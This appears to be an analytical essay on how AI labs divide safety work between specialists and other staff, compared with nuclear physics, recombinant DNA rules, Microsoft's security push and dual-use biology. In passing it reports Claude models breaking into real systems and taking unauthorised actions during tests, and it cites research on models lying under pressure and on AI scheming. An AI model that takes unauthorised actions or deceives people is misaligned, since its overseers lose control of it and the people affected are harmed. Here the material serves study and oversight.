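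The pledge was too vague to give the team much protection. The team's budget came up for review every quarter, and the people who decided on its requests for extra resources were also responsible for the rest of the company's research and technology. Kahn's sources thought Sutskever was the only team member with enough influence to win arguments over resources, and he stopped working at OpenAI after voting to remove Altman in November 2023. NASA's safety staff had been in a similar position.

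Outsiders could not see how much compute the team received, although they could see the pledge, the resignations and the team's published research. OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. His sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company, which made former employees sign agreements not to criticise it. Altman said that OpenAI had never enforced the clause that put people's shares at risk, and that he had not known about it.

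It is even harder to tell whether integration worked. Daniel Kokotajlo, who quit OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) in August that only about 16 of some 30 people who had worked on the safety of human-level AI were still there. This is one critic's estimate, but if it is right, nearly half of the people OpenAI could have integrated had left.

OpenAI has since gone further, merging safety and research under a new vice-president in July 2026 as its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). This may bring safety staff closer to the engineering, as the Columbia investigators wanted, but it also makes one executive responsible for both the research and checking it, which is the arrangement they blamed.

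The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophic harm. Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists. Outsiders cannot be sure which account is right without access to the company's staff list.

### Anthropic's integrated approach

Anthropic says it integrates safety into everything it does. When Olson asked about Glass.ai's count of its safety staff, Anthropic told her that safety was "not siloed into one function". It also has separate teams for alignment and interpretability, so it seems to combine specialist teams with safety work across the company. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* says that many of its goals will require different departments to work together. This is plausible, because preventing model theft, for example, depends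 on the people who run the servers.

The reply is almost impossible to disprove. If everybody works on safety, outsiders can't check the claim by counting safety staff. They would learn more from knowing how often a product team had delayed a launch because of a safety test, and who could overrule that decision. Olson also quotes Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research until he resigned in February 2026. He wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". This is one person's account, and it doesn't identify any decision that went wrong.

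The events of 2026 provide a better test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking for these tests, and an error in another organisation's test environment had left them connected to the internet. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave a Claude model internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions.

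In the first three cases, Anthropic had in effect handed another organisation the safety task of keeping the models contained. Neither organisation seems to have noticed the mistake for some time. According to a letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, an American congressman, the earliest incident took place in April and went undetected for roughly three months. Anthropic started checking its records two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Casar is a critic of the company, but he takes these dates from its own account.

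Anthropic also temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* lists this among the changes the company announced after the incidents. eSecurity Planet places the move in an earlier company-wide security push, which would mean it was not a response to the incidents.

On either account, Anthropic moved more people than the 119 safety staff Glass.ai had found. The move supports integration in one respect, since product engineers know the systems they have to secure, and Microsoft had done something similar with its Windows developers in 2002. But if these engineers had already been giving security enough attention, Anthropic would have had less reason to move them. The example also has limited relevance to alignment research, because an engineer can probably learn to close a security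 gap much faster than she can learn to detect deception in a model.

Outsiders can check some of this. Anthropic now requires organisations that test its unreleased models with weakened safeguards to cut off internet access by default and confirm the isolation before every test, and those organisations know whether Anthropic enforces the rule. Outsiders can't check how long the 150 engineers stayed or what they achieved. ITPro reported that Anthropic was still "planning" an independent review with METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models. METR had already published a review of OpenAI's incident.

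### When a safety result is also a capabilities result

Even a well-organised company may struggle to separate the two kinds of research, because the same result can count as both. Ren and colleagues' 2024 comparison of safety tests with general ability was an attempt to measure this overlap. Their score for general ability came from a method called principal component analysis, which finds the weighted average of the ordinary test scores that best captures the differences between the models. They then calculated the rank correlation between this score and each safety test. If no models are tied, it is

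1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. In a ranking of 26 models, the correlation of 78.7% that they found for MT-Bench would mean that a model's two ranks typically differed by about five places. If the rankings had nothing to do with each other, the typical difference would be nearly 11.

This matters for the division of labour because a safety team could spend a year on a problem that its colleagues were about to solve by training a larger model. Specialists should do more good on problems that persist or get worse as models improve. But a correlation across models doesn't establish causation. The companies that train the most capable models may also put the most effort into training them to behave well, so scores on a safety test could correlate with general ability even if capabilities research did nothing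 to improve them. The exact figures are also out of date, because they describe models that are more than two years old.

Later research suggests that better tests can separate some safety properties from general capability, even where the two had looked inseparable. Many tests of truthfulness ask factual questions, so a model that knows more scores higher without being more honest. In *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), Ren and another group of colleagues first asked models neutral questions to find out what they believed, then put them under pressure to say something else. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest. Honesty therefore remained a problem for specialists, though a test of factual knowledge would have suggested that the problem was disappearing.

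Chen and colleagues' work also suggests that safety can be separated from the rest, since Claude could reduce the ten faults it worked on without making the models significantly worse at other things. But Chen and colleagues did not reject methods that made a model more capable. A company that wanted to keep safety research apart from capabilities research would have to check for that as well.

### When specialists become isolated

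Specialists who work apart from other researchers may stop learning from them. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, examines whether this has happened between AI safety, in its narrower sense, and AI ethics. Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and searched them for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms. They then used a language model to remove papers that weren't about either subject. Of the 6,442 papers left, 2,874 matched only safety terms, 2,959 matched only ethics terms and 609 matched both.

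Roytburg and Miller then looked at who had written papers together, leaving out authors with only one paper. They found that 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same category. The figure would have been about 50% if the authors who kept to one subject had chosen partners from among themselves at random and everyone had collaborated equally often. But 51% of all the authors in this network had used terms from both lists in their papers, which is hard to reconcile with a division into two closed groups.

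The evidence that the links between safety and ethics researchers are fragile is weaker than it first appears. According to the preprint of *Mind the Gap!*, the best-connected 5% of authors lay on 88.1% of the shortest co-author chains between the two groups. When Roytburg and Miller assigned the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random, the figure was still 86.4%, so most of this concentration has little to do with the two subjects. A better sign of separation is that chains of five steps or fewer connected only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with the 21.5% expected by chance.

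Co-authorship also misses people who read each other's work but don't write together. And the study did not measure the distance between safety and capabilities researchers, which matters more to the efficiency researcher because she needs her safety colleagues to understand what she is building.

Safety researchers may also be cut off from critics. Transformer reports that many publish on their own forums because conference review takes months, which seems far too long to people who expect human-level AI within a few years. When the AI professor David Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they avoid the usual conferences, a common answer was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. University researchers who study language complain that newcomers to interpretability keep rediscovering known methods. Some academics also fear that research on whether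 AI systems scheme against people could repeat the mistakes of early research on ape language, in which scientists too readily saw the results they hoped for.

Money reinforces these ties. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI. It is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies, and there are few other places to learn how such models work. Their background doesn't make METR's reviews wrong, but an organisation can share a company's assumptions without being funded by it.

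Transformer relies on interviews and examples, so it can't show how common these problems are. The people it describes can also reasonably argue that close contacts let them work quickly, but speed doesn't help if they all miss the same thing. Moving them into product teams would give them different colleagues, but not necessarily more critical ones, since those colleagues have their own reasons to believe a model is safe.

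### Which tasks specialists can take over

A specialist can take over a task if she can get the information it requires and somebody has to act on what she finds. Most research on new methods meets both conditions. A separate team can study how to detect deception, or how to supervise systems that are smarter than people, as long as it has access to the models and to compute that a product manager can't take away.

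Specialists should also do the final checks before release, because the people who built a system want it to succeed. But if the company doesn't give the specialists the power to stop a release, they can only advise. If a safety team reports a serious problem and an executive releases the model anyway, responsibility lies with the executive.

Noticing problems during design is much harder to hand over to specialists. Suppose engineers make 1,000 changes to a model's training in a year, and 20 of those changes create a safety problem. A safety team with time to examine 100 changes at random would find about two of the 20, even if it recognised every problem it saw. If the engineers instead ran a quick test on each change and flagged 50 that looked odd, including 15 of the harmful ones, the team could find those 15 in half the time. The team would still need to do its own random checks, because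 the quick test would miss five problems and an engineer in a hurry may not flag her own work.

So the efficiency researcher can let specialists design the quick test and interpret a strange result, but she has to run the test herself and tell them which shortcuts she took.

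## How other fields divided responsibility for dangerous work

Physicists, biologists and programmers have also had to decide what to leave to specialists and what to expect of everyone else. This section compares four cases: physicists' campaign over nuclear weapons, biologists' rules for genetic engineering, Microsoft's effort to make Windows secure, and the attempt to keep terrorists from using biological research. For each, it covers who did the protective work, what their colleagues had to do, what prompted the arrangement and how it turned out.

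### Physicists and nuclear weapons

Some of the people who built the atomic bomb were among the first to object to its use. In June 1945, James Franck and six colleagues at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory sent the US government a report urging it to demonstrate the bomb to other nations before using it against Japan. The government bombed two Japanese cities that August without a demonstration.

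Many more physicists became involved that autumn, when Congress considered the May-Johnson bill. It would have given a new commission sweeping powers over atomic research and punished breaches of secrecy with up to ten years in prison. The American Physical Society describes an unprecedented publicity campaign, in which scientists argued that civilians should control atomic energy, that secrecy would damage science and that atomic weapons needed international control. But Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and, with some misgivings, Robert Oppenheimer found the bill acceptable, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

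The campaigners formed the Federation of American Scientists, which had nearly 2,500 members by 1948, according to the Federation's *Our History*, and about 3,000 at its height, according to *Nuclear Protest Movements*. The Federation says it was instrumental in passing the McMahon Act of 1946, which put civilians in charge of atomic energy, and the encyclopedia article *Federation of American Scientists* also describes its role as important. But the act kept strict secrecy, and the campaign for international control failed. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, and the United States went on to build tens of thousands of nuclear weapons under civilian control.

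The movement continued to depend on volunteers. From 1957, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met at the Pugwash conferences to discuss how to reduce the danger of nuclear war. In 1969, the Federation had an annual budget of about $7,000 and a mostly unpaid staff.

In 1968, some scientists tried to involve a whole university in opposing the misuse of scientific knowledge. That December, 50 senior professors at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) signed a statement against it, the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Founding Document* (1968). One of its organisers, the physicist Kurt Gottfried, thought it "struck a chord" because of the Vietnam War, a planned missile defence system and the election of Richard Nixon, according to EBSCO's *Union of Concerned Scientists Is Founded*. Students wanted a research strike, but most professors thought this naive and counterproductive.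 They settled on what a book review on the history website Bunk calls a "division of labor", in which the professors persuaded MIT to endorse a day of talks on 4 March 1969 and students could attend the talks or go on strike.

Scientists at Columbia, Stanford, Berkeley and many other universities joined the stoppage. Physics Today also reported opposition, including a 16-hour "work-in" organised by a physicist at Argonne National Laboratory. At MIT, a group of professors who had not joined the Union of Concerned Scientists supported a critical examination of research but had reservations about the stoppage. They wrote in their *Public Statement* that nobody could be "unconcerned about the vast dangers" of the time. Like many AI researchers who want more safety work, they shared the concern but did not agree on what it required them to do.

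Nobody required other physicists to do anything. Specialists called health physicists protected laboratory workers from radiation but had no say in how governments used the bomb. Rogaway noted that weapons makers still found it easy to recruit scientists, and the size of the arsenal makes it unlikely that the campaigners left the laboratories short of staff.

### The rules for genetic engineering

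Molecular biologists took precautions before anything had gone wrong. By 1973, they could join DNA from different organisms and copy the result, known as recombinant DNA, inside bacteria. Some feared they might accidentally create a new disease. In July 1974, a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg publicly asked colleagues to pause certain experiments. About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California the following February to decide whether to end the pause.

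Participants at the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA agreed that most of the work could go ahead if laboratories contained the organisms they made. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) said that researchers should plan for containment when they design an experiment, and should match the containment to the estimated risk as closely as possible. It described four levels of containment.

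| Estimated risk | Example of an experiment | Some of the precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats; no eating, drinking or smoking |
| Low | Joining DNA from harmless species that do not normally exchange genes | Restricted access; no sucking liquids into a pipette by mouth |
| Moderate | Copying unidentified pieces of mammal DNA in bacteria | Gloves; lower air pressure inside the laboratory; organisms that grow poorly outside it |
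| High | Making a very virulent germ resistant to a useful antibiotic | Air locks; showers on leaving; organisms that rigorous tests show cannot spread |

They thought some experiments were too dangerous for any existing laboratory. These included copying DNA from highly dangerous germs, copying genes for toxins, and growing more than ten litres of a culture that could make harmful products.

Everyone who worked with recombinant DNA had duties under this scheme. Each researcher had to consider whether an experiment needed more containment than the general rules suggested. Laboratory heads had to explain the dangers to their staff before work began, and everyone needed training, including in emergency procedures.

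Some of the protective work required other skills. Little was known about how laboratory bacteria survived elsewhere. Berg and colleagues acknowledged that molecular biologists did not generally do the experiments needed to find out, and wanted them to collaborate with specialists in infection and microbial ecology. Geneticists were also developing bacteria that could hardly multiply outside a laboratory, and people at the meeting agreed to share improved versions freely. A biologist could then use a safer organism without knowing how to make one, much as the efficiency researcher can run a refusal test someone else designed.

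In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines for recombinant DNA research. According to the encyclopedia article *Asilomar Conference*, they were modelled on the rules set at that meeting. The guidelines applied to laboratories that received NIH money for this research and required institutions to have committees to oversee it. A laboratory that ignored them risked losing its funding, so compliance did not depend only on each researcher's conscience. Companies that used their own money could choose whether to follow the guidelines.

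NIH relaxed the guidelines within a few years. Berg and colleagues had expected this, since they wanted the strictest standards at the beginning and thought many of the dangers might prove smaller than they feared. Some biologists had imagined epidemics caused by laboratory bacteria carrying foreign genes. These did not happen, perhaps because the precautions prevented them or perhaps because there was little to prevent. The rules dealt with accidents and did little to stop anyone who wanted to cause harm.

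### Microsoft's security push

Microsoft changed how its programmers worked after security flaws in its products had harmed customers. In 2001, a computer worm called Code Red spread through a flaw in the company's web server software. People also found a major flaw in Windows XP within months of its release that year, according to Route Fifty's *When software development produces a lemon, make lemonade* (2014). On 15 January 2002, Bill Gates, the company's chairman, sent all employees a memo on what he called "trustworthy computing". He wanted Microsoft's products to be as reliable and secure as electricity, water and telephone services.

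Microsoft already had security specialists, but they could not have read millions of lines of Windows code alone. According to an eWeek timeline, the company spent January planning a "security push" and preparing courses for it. In February, it took more than 70 development teams off their projects for training, and in March it delayed a new version of its server software. InternetNews' *Microsoft Spent $100M on Trustworthy Computing* reports that more than 8,500 engineers stopped their normal work for two months to look for security problems in the code. Gates said every Windows engineer and several thousand others had learned how to write secure software.

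This was roughly 1,400 years of work. Gates put the cost at more than $100 million by July 2002, and *Microsoft Shelled Out Millions on Security* (Fisher, 2002) attributes most of that to the halt in development. InternetNews' *Microsoft Promises a More Secure 2003* reports that by the memo's first anniversary, the company's figures had risen to ten weeks, $200 million and about 11,000 trained engineers.

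Microsoft's security push came late for the products then in development. Redmond Channel Partner's *Managing Expectations on Trustworthy Computing* (2003) pointed out that engineers were two years into developing Windows Server 2003 when they reviewed it for mistakes in code they had written before security became a priority. It is easier to find careless code in a review than to change the design of an operating system.

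Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022) says that in 2008 the company published its Security Development Lifecycle, which describes how it considers security and privacy at every stage of development. Microsoft still needed specialists after training its other engineers, and in 2022 it employed more than 8,500 security experts. In Microsoft's *Looking forward trustworthy computing* (2014), an executive wrote that the company still needed some central tools and oversight but that they were "simply not sufficient", because attackers had become more capable and Microsoft released software more often.

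Later assessments of the effort were favourable. Route Fifty wrote in 2014 that Microsoft had reduced the number of vulnerabilities in its operating systems. Silicon UK's *Microsoft’s Trustworthy Computing*, published ten years after the memo, reported that experts inside and outside the company thought Windows had become much harder to break into. But Microsoft made many other changes during those years, so it is hard to say how much the two-month push contributed. The number of known flaws is also an unreliable measure because it can rise when more people look for them.

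Customers did not benefit immediately. A year after the memo, Microsoft announced a flaw that could affect three versions of its server software, all on sale before the push. Microsoft planned to support one of them until 2007. Even if engineers had written perfect code from 2002 onwards, many customers would have kept using the old code for years.

### Biologists and deliberate misuse

The rules for recombinant DNA were designed for researchers who wanted to prevent harm. Biologists paid more attention to deliberate misuse after September 2001, when someone began posting letters containing anthrax in the United States, killing five people. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* (Rappert, 2014) describes how scrutiny then spread from dangerous germs to published results. One such result, from earlier in 2001, came from an Australian attempt to develop a contraceptive for rodents.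 Scientists added a gene to the mousepox virus, and the altered virus killed many mice, including some that had been immunised. Some people worried that the same technique could make smallpox deadlier.

In 2003, 32 journal editors agreed to change or reject papers if the potential harm of publishing them outweighed the benefit. Later that year, a report from the US National Academies listed seven kinds of experiment that needed review, such as making a vaccine ineffective or a germ more contagious. In 2007, a federal advisory board proposed that the lead researcher should first decide whether a project was of concern. The institution's specialists would then review only the projects that researchers had flagged.

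Researchers and editors flagged very little biology research as potentially dangerous. Of a sample of 16,000 manuscripts submitted to the American Society for Microbiology's journals, three received an extra security review. Nature's publisher identified 28 of 74,000 biology submissions between 2005 and 2008 as having potential for misuse and rejected none of them for that reason. Perhaps very little research was dangerous, or perhaps people did not recognise the danger. Rappert thinks the way reviewers defined and assessed the risks helps to explain the low numbers.

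Some journal editors had given little thought to dual-use research, which can do good or harm. *One Study, Two Paths* describes a survey of 400 life-science journals. Of the 155 that replied, only 7.7% had a written policy on dual-use research. One editor seemed to think a dual-use policy meant using two methods of peer review.

In 2007 the American Association for the Advancement of Science and the US National Research Council sent a questionnaire to some of the association's life scientists, and they published the results in 2009. According to the National Academies' announcement, *Survey samples life scientists' views on 'dual use' research and bioterrorism* (2009), some had broken off collaborations, decided against research projects or kept results to themselves because they feared misuse. No rule required this. The committee behind the report found more such people than it had expected,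 but the announcement gave no percentage.

The committee warned that the results were hard to generalise to all American life scientists because the response rate was low and the sample might not have represented the field well. Biologists who worried about misuse may have been more willing to reply, in which case the true share who had changed their work was smaller. Not every change was clearly an improvement. A few respondents described foreigners as security risks, and the committee's chair, Ronald Atlas, thought some scientists might be overreacting by excluding them. Most respondents wanted their professional societies to adopt a code of conduct, but only a minority supported more federal oversight.

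A smaller survey at American national laboratories found less change. Burkbank, Wijesinha Rose and colleagues (2008), in *Education and Outreach in the Life Sciences*, received 47 usable replies, and few respondents had altered their research because of concerns about misuse. More than half had attended a government training course on the subject, so they were probably better informed than most biologists. Half thought their research had dual-use potential, but only 4% thought it belonged to one of the seven categories, so a rule limited to those categories would have applied to very few of them.

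More recent evidence suggests that many biologists accept responsibility for misuse but seldom think about it. Greene, Relman and Palmer (2025), in *Unmet Expectations*, surveyed 127 researchers at one American university in early 2022, asking separate groups about different risks. Of those asked about deliberate misuse, 82% at least slightly agreed that they had an unofficial responsibility to consider it. Only two out of 31 thought about misuse at least as often as they said a typical scientist in their field should, compared with seven out of 25 for laboratory accidents.

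Training may explain part of the difference, since 70% of respondents had been trained on accidents and 13% on misuse. But only 7% had been trained on the risks of publishing dangerous information, and eight out of 28 met their own standard on those risks. Most respondents thought career pressure discouraged scientists from considering these risks, and only seven thought it encouraged them to consider any of them. The groups were small. Most respondents also thought that even a careless member of their laboratory could do little or no harm, so some may have had good reason not to think about misuse often.

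Specialists may have the same gaps in their knowledge. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* describes discussions with Swiss life scientists in which people who worked with dangerous germs said they routinely considered misuse. But participants thought awareness was low in other areas, even among biosafety officers. A researcher who leaves misuse to her institution's biosafety officer may be relying on someone whose training covered only accidents.

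Greene and colleagues suggest giving every project a quick initial check so that specialists can concentrate on the few that need more attention. The Netherlands Biosecurity Office has already published a checklist for this purpose. The survey by Greene and colleagues also suggests doing the check early. On a five-point scale, respondents rated the burden of dealing with dangerous information at 2.4 when designing a project and 3.3 when writing it up, by which time a scientist has spent months or years on the work and needs a publication.

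### What the four histories have in common

| Field | Who did the protective work | What others had to do | What prompted it | How it turned out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear physics | Volunteers campaigned; health physicists protected workers | Nothing | The bomb, then the Vietnam War | Civilians gained control, but the arsenal grew |
| Recombinant DNA | Specialists in containment and local committees | Follow containment rules and train staff | Fear of an accident | The feared epidemics did not happen |
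| Windows security | Security specialists | Take a course and review code | Attacks and customers' complaints | Windows became harder to break into |
| Dual-use biology | Advisory boards and reviewers | Notice and report research of concern | The anthrax letters | Reviewers saw very few cases |

The histories partly support a pattern in which a small group of specialists does the difficult work and everyone else has a few minimum duties. Recombinant DNA and Windows security fit it well. Dual-use biology fits it formally, but most researchers had little help carrying out their duties. Nuclear physics doesn't fit, because physicists who ignored the campaign broke no rule.

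Fields often divide responsibility for dangerous work after a disaster or scandal, though the biologists at Asilomar acted without one. Such a shock doesn't guarantee a good arrangement. The resolution cryptographers passed after Snowden's revelations didn't require anyone to change their research, and NASA's safety staff still depended on the shuttle programme for money 17 years after the Challenger disaster.

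People seem to have taken minimum duties most seriously when the duties were specific and somebody could enforce them. A Windows engineer knew she had to attend a course and review certain code, and her manager could see whether she had. NIH could withhold money from a laboratory that lacked the right equipment. By contrast, a biologist who had to decide whether her own project might help a terrorist often had no training in judging this and had a good reason to answer no.

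This explanation is plausible, but four chosen cases are not enough to establish what makes an arrangement succeed. These histories are well known partly because people organised, held meetings and kept records. A fair test would also include fields that made similar rules and failed, and fields that made none and came to no harm. The four cases differ in so many ways that several explanations fit equally well. Microsoft may have done better than the physicists because it gave its staff specific tasks, because it could give them orders, or because fixing software is easier than ending an arms race.

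### How far the comparison applies to AI

Commercial pressure is much stronger in AI than it was in molecular biology in 1975. Berg and colleagues noted that recombinant DNA had no practical applications at the time. The pause in recombinant DNA research delayed some biologists' experiments, but nobody lost customers, whereas an AI company that pauses may lose customers to a competitor.

Microsoft's example shows that a company under commercial pressure can still stop work for two months. But insecure software was hurting Microsoft's own customers, and they were complaining, so better security also made Windows easier to sell. An AI company has a similar reason to fix a model that leaks its customers' data. It has less reason to fix one that helps a customer deceive somebody else, because the victim may not be a customer.

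AI models are also easier to copy than dangerous organisms. The rules for recombinant DNA relied on air locks, small quantities and bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory. A company can keep a model on its own servers, but if it publishes the model or somebody steals it, other people can run copies on any suitable computer. Microsoft could send corrections to people who had already bought Windows, and most of them had good reason to install them, but someone who downloaded a model to misuse it would have no reason to do so. Minimum duties in AI therefore need to apply mainly before a model leaves the company.

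Easy copying also helps safety work, because specialists who have designed a good safety test can give it to every AI researcher in the world almost for free. The biologists who developed safer bacteria, by contrast, had to send them to each laboratory.

Minimum duties can be enforced without licensing. Molecular biologists and Windows programmers didn't need a licence, but NIH enforced its rules through funding, and Microsoft could rely on its authority as an employer. AI researchers don't need a licence either, but the lack of a single body that most of them depend on is a bigger obstacle. A public funder has little influence over a company that raises billions of dollars from investors, and a company's managers can set duties only for their own staff. Conferences can reach some of the remaining researchers, but not people who never submit papers.

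Governments can also control materials instead of people. After the anthrax letters, the United States tightened its rules on who could possess dangerous germs. Biologists in the 2009 survey were more willing to accept limits on access to germs than on what they could publish. In AI, the closest equivalent to the germs is the advanced chips companies use to train large models. Controls on chips would do little to restrict research that makes training cheaper, and the efficiency researcher's method would reduce the number of chips needed.

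Like AI researchers, the biologists at Asilomar disagreed about the size of the risk, and Berg and colleagues admitted that their first estimates would be partly intuitive. But few, if any, thought the work was free from risk, and they could agree to start with strict rules and relax them as they learned more. They also knew which experiments would help settle the question, such as testing whether their bacteria could survive outside the laboratory.

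AI researchers can settle some of their disagreements in the same way, for example by measuring whether a cheaper training method makes a model more willing to help with weapons. They have no comparable test for whether a future system would turn against its developers, and they disagree about whether experiments on present systems provide much evidence about this. Researchers who disagree about the chance of catastrophe could still agree that everyone should run an inexpensive test before handing over a new method, but they would find it much harder to agree that 8,500 engineers should stop work for two months.
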